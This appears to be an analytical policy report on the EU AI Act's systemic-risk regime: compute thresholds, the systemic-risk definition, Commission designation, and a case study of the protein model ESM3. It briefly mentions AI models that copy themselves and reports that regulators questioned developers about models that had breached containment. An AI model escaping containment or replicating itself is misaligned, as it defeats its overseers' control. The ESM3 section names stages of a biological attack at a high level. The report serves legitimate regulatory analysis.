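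Distillation is a harder problem for the presumption. In Burden and colleagues' tests, the distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model outscored Meta's far larger Llama 3.1. Epoch AI estimates Llama 3.1's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. By the formula 6PD, the DeepSeek model would need about 120 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the largest dataset in the Commission's examples. The presumption therefore almost certainly covers Llama 3.1 but not the higher-scoring DeepSeek model.

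The threshold also ignores compute spent when people use a model. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and more computation at that stage can produce better answers from the same weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the Act's threshold does not address this. It cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training threshold:

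- fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model;
- reusing components of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- spending more compute when the model runs.

The Commission's count covers the training behind reused weights, which should deal with much of the second and third. It also counts fine-tuning, but this may add very little to the total. It doesn't cover the fourth at all. Epoch AI, for example, would not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores, because the extra computation these models use when they run may distort the relationship between the two. It thinks the smaller versions, such as o3-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

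Adding this compute to the total would not work well because the amount depends on how customers use the model, and the provider can't know it before training.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a separate objection, that the regime relies on self-reported figures from companies. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods of estimation, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such investigations would catch some false reports, but they would also flag honest developers with efficient methods. Flagging those developers might still be useful, since the threshold is most likely to miss their models.

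A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the same Joint Research Centre series, proposes measuring high-impact capabilities through benchmarks. It compares models' general capability using principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many test scores into a few underlying measures. This is much closer than compute to the definition in Article 3(64). It could identify a strong distilled model and exclude an outdated large one, but only once the model exists, so compute would still be needed to determine which providers must notify before training.

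### The dispute over raising the threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. The duty is loose because the article sets no deadline or formula and doesn't specify whether the thresholds should rise or fall.

France wanted the threshold raised, and in January 2025 it asked the Commission to update it before the duties began to apply that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July Germany was also pushing for a higher figure, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Both governments wanted to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer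 scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year. They argued that the current threshold covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can properly examine only a limited number of models. They wanted to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced.

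Epoch AI's list gives a rough idea of the effect. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the Claude estimate is speculative. Both of Mistral's models on the list would fall below the higher threshold, which helps explain France's interest. In mid-2025, that threshold might have captured fewer models than Erben and colleagues intended. But if compute kept growing fourfold a year, the successor to a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 about a year later, so the proposed figure is probably closer to their target now.

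Any new fixed number would go out of date in the same way. Erben and colleagues also considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A relative threshold would follow Article 3(64) more faithfully, but a competitor's announcement could move a model from one side of the threshold to the other during training. Leading companies could also time their disclosures to influence the figure. Regular reviews with advance guidance seem more workable, since training runs typically take two to six months and developers need to know which rules will apply.

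In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by MLex. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. The July amendments to the Act did not change the threshold, and no delegated act to change it appears to have reached the draft stage by early December 2026.

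The same internal note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. But Erben and colleagues accept an imperfect threshold partly because the Commission can designate models below it. If the Commission raises the threshold without developing those criteria, it will relieve providers of older models but have no better way to find a distilled or reasoning model that matches frontier models despite using little training compute.

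## What systemic risk means and how the Commission can designate a model

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model to the people who use products built on it.

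### Specific to high-impact capabilities

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, by Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, sets out three ways to read the word "specific":

- By category: a kind of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, counts only if less advanced models don't pose it at all.
- By level: a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models, taking probability and severity together.
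- By shared capability: a risk counts if it comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, even one that older models also have, such as writing text.

Reading by category would leave very few systemic risks, because older models already pose most of these risks to some degree. Hacker and colleagues would like the Act to cover more, but they conclude that reading by level fits it best. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and it links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. For example, a chatbot from 2023 might give a would-be attacker some help with a biological weapon, but on the reading by level, the risk is systemic if a newer model gives far more help.

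A severe risk therefore falls outside the definition if it is equally severe in old and new models. False statements by chatbots, known as hallucinations, are a hard case because better models tend to make fewer of them. One study the paper cites found hallucination rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow way to include hallucinations, by showing that advanced models do more harm because their errors are more convincing.

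### Market impact and the value chain

The reference to the Union market reflects the Act's legal basis, which includes the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. Hacker and colleagues object that some serious harms have little to do with markets, such as large-scale discrimination, which violates people's dignity whether or not it affects trade. They would delete the phrase, and until then they would read "market" broadly enough to include the fundamental rights that help constitute it.

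The phrase probably excludes less than they fear. Harm on this scale usually has economic effects too. In their example, biased hiring tools match workers to the wrong jobs. The definition also expressly allows the market impact to come from negative effects on fundamental rights.

The value-chain condition is easiest to apply to a flaw that other products inherit. If Alpha's model has a security weakness, Beta's recruitment tool and every other product built on the model may have it too. The condition is harder to apply when one attacker uses one chatbot to design a weapon. The best argument that it still applies is probably that the dangerous capability itself spreads, because any product built on the model could offer it.

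### The examples and the four risks in the code

Recital 110 gives many examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions lower barriers to developing weapons, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. According to the recital, these risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on its autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

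The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and published in July 2025, singles out four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as help with building a weapon;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model;
- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

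The drafters of the code deliberately narrowed its list of systemic risks. By the third draft, they had limited it to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, according to *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). Hacker and colleagues criticise the list for leaving out fundamental rights. The code requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will give these as much attention as the listed ones.

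The Commission has since described the duties more broadly. Its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks. The press release doesn't change the code, but a provider that assessed only the four risks would risk falling short of its duties.

### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

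Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk once it has high-impact capabilities, even if no one has identified an actual risk. The European Commission applies the article literally.

Hacker and colleagues argue that a model qualifies only if it has the capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, the Act would cover a frontier model even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from causing harm.

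The definition gives them some support. If a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, only models with those capabilities can pose it, but not all of them necessarily do.

However, the procedure for contesting a classification favours the Commission. *Article 52* lets a provider show that its model is an exception, so the model's capabilities can't be conclusive. But the provider would not need an exception if classification required proof of risk from the start.

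The most natural reading is that high-impact capabilities are enough for classification unless the provider proves an exception. The dispute is then mostly about who bears the burden of proof. If Hacker and colleagues are right, Alpha could wait for the Commission to show that its frontier model poses a systemic risk, whereas on the Commission's reading Alpha already has the duties. The guardrail example doesn't help Alpha much, because the Commission refuses to treat safety measures as grounds for an exemption.

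Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and systemic risk is the risk specific to those capabilities. These rules can also look circular, but strictly they aren't, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparing models with one another and doesn't mention risk. The objection is stronger in practice. If the Commission never accepts that a model has the capabilities but not the risk, the definition of systemic risk will affect what providers must assess but not which providers the duties cover.

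Hacker and colleagues would have the Act define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and then state separately which models Article 55 covers. The Act could still cover only some models for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement. Separating the two questions would make the Act clearer and need not change who has duties.

### Systemic risk in finance and on platforms

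Financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before the EU applied it to AI. The EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The danger comes from the connections between institutions. In the classic case, one bank fails, its creditors lose money, and some of them fail in turn.

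The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, doesn't define the term. It instead lists four groups of risks that platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess:

- illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's wellbeing.

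| | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | Definition based on disruption of the whole system | List of risks | Definition based on model capabilities |
| Main source of risk | Shocks and links between institutions | Design and use of very large platforms | The most advanced general-purpose models |
| How harm spreads | From one institution to the next | Among users | From a model to products built on it |

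Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act loses the attention to interactions that made the financial concept of systemic risk useful. For example, several banks using different models trained on similar data might all sell the same assets at once, even if none of the models were at the frontier. In another of their examples, xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, and the platform X spread them. The harm came from combining a model with a platform, and less advanced image models can produce such pictures too.

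They also object that the standard moves, so a model can lose its status because a competitor releases a better one, even though the model and its uses haven't changed. The Digital Services Act has less of this problem because a platform's status depends on its own user numbers. The AI Act's fixed compute threshold reduces the problem.

The AI Act's approach also has advantages. It gives an identifiable company duties before any harm occurs, and its definition limits what regulators can demand. Critics of the Digital Services Act complain that its open-ended list leaves too much to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. Some of the AI Act's gaps come from regulating models at all. Alpha can test its own model, but it can't easily assess how that model will interact with its competitors' models inside a bank.

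The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a very large platform contains a general-purpose model. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that manages its risks under the DSA is then presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if the platform's assessment considers how the model and the platform amplify each other's risks.

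### How designation works

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. Article 51(1)(b) allows this when the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Others can prompt a designation only by persuading the Commission or the panel to act.

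The Commission must take account of seven criteria in Annex XIII. The compliance company Prighter reproduces the annex in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. In shortened form, the criteria are:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the dataset;
- (c) training compute, or other signs of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the types of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
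- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market through its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight the criteria or set a number that a model must meet. *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment. The Commission could still designate a small distilled model that scores low on parameters and compute but high on benchmarks and users. Article 52(4) also lets the Commission update the criteria by delegated act.

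The extra duties begin when the European Commission informs the provider of its decision to designate a model. But if the provider should have notified the Commission about the model and did not, the Commission can designate it under Article 52(1). The duties then date back to when the model first met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. If the Commission designated Alpha's model on 1 February 2027, Alpha could apply from 1 August. It would need to give objective, detailed and new reasons that had arisen since the decision. If the Commission upheld the designation, Alpha would have to wait another six months before applying again. Since the standard rises as the most advanced models improve, the release of much stronger models might itself be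 a new reason.

### Does reach belong in the test?

Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This presumption applies only to criterion (f), so the Commission must still consider the other six criteria before deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

A model's wide reach creates different risks than advanced capabilities do. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. One conversation has little effect, but millions could shift public opinion. This could happen without a frontier model or anyone intending harm. The researchers think such risks are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certainly already occurring.

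The Act is inconsistent about whether these risks count. Recital 111 says that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market through its reach. Article 51(1)(b) also accepts an equivalent "impact". But under Article 3(65), reach is only one way for a risk to have a significant impact, and the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

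Suppose an outdated chatbot has 50 million users and a persistent political bias. The Commission could designate it because of its reach. Article 55 would then require the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the bias wouldn't count as a systemic risk if it were just as strong in other models of any quality. Röttger and colleagues think that most of the code's obligations could work for reach-related risks, for example if providers included bias tests in their risk reports. That could make the duties useful, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict in the definition.

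Reach fits better as an additional factor for models whose capabilities are already close to the frontier. Wide use makes a dangerous capability available to more people, which is consistent with recital 110. Röttger and colleagues likewise propose reach as one criterion among others.

The researchers define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and they would count everyone who sends more than a set number of requests in a given period. Beta might be a single customer of Alpha's programming interface while serving a million people, so Beta would have to report its users too. The researchers leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports. Downloads and social media mentions are poor substitutes because they don't show how many people use a model. Surveys fail because most people don't know which model version they are using.

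### Has the Commission designated anything?

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designation or published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. Neither its August press release on enforcement nor its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, mentions a designation or the list. The November publication also reports no qualified alert.

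The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and by November they were still deciding the scope of their first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control. They had, however, contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment.

Until the Commission publishes its list of models with systemic risk, a company that wants to modify a model may not know whether it could take on the full safety duties. The list should cover every model with systemic risk, including those that providers notified themselves, although the Commission may protect trade secrets. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for publishing it.

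Designation also depends on the Commission finding out about models that nobody has notified. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and evaluation results. The Commission would need much the same capacity to spot candidates for designation.

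### A test case: ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins. A user gives ESM3 some information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, but the larger two are available only through an online interface.

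The Commission could designate ESM3 only if the model counted as general-purpose. ESM3 easily meets the integration condition, since other software can use its predictions to screen mutations or rank protein designs. Whether it is general enough is less clear. It can generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, label functions and improve designs step by step. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that these could be "a wide range of distinct tasks", even though they all concern proteins. Recital 98 supports their reading because ESM3 has more than a billion parameters. Recital 99 counts against it because its examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video.

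The Commission's guidelines are a bigger obstacle, because their criterion covers only models that generate language or that generate images or video from text. The Commission's reasons for singling out language plainly concern human language, even though an amino-acid sequence is also a string of letters. Its examples of excluded models include those that only simulate physical systems, which Qureshi and colleagues consider a close match for ESM3.

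The image part of the criterion provides a better argument for counting ESM3 as a general-purpose model. If image generators qualify because varied images can serve many purposes, a model that generates varied proteins might qualify too, since those proteins could range from medicines to industrial enzymes. Qureshi and colleagues don't discuss the guidelines' exception for general models that fail the criterion, so they overstate how firmly the guidelines exclude ESM3. Still, the Commission's examples suggest that it would regard protein design as a narrow field.

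The compute figure is also doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which they say has 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. By the formula 6PD, that would take far less:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The same formula gives about 4.5 × 10^23 for the 98-billion-parameter version, so the published figure is probably for that version. The paper's analysis of misuse focuses on the small open version, which probably also fails the compute part of the criterion. The large version passes that part, but its online interface has safety filters.

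If ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission would still have to find that the model had capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The compute presumption doesn't apply, because even the higher figure is about a tenth of 10^25 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues rely instead on Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences, and on ESM3's position at the frontier of protein design. They also divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation.

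Annex XIII supports this part of the argument. Criterion (d) refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, which suggests comparing ESM3 with other biological models rather than with chatbots. The evidence of danger is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and lack experimental validation, and they cite other researchers who doubt whether current biological tools add much to real-world risk. A model can also make an attack easier without having high-impact capabilities. The Commission would do better to rely on the word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b).

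Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, preferably together with broader guidelines. But designation would depend on the contested claim that ESM3 is general-purpose, which the provider could challenge in court. It would also come late for the open version, since restricting access now would not remove copies people have already downloaded. More ambitiously, they propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. That would take longer, but the Commission would no longer have to interpret "general" broadly enough to cover a specialist model.
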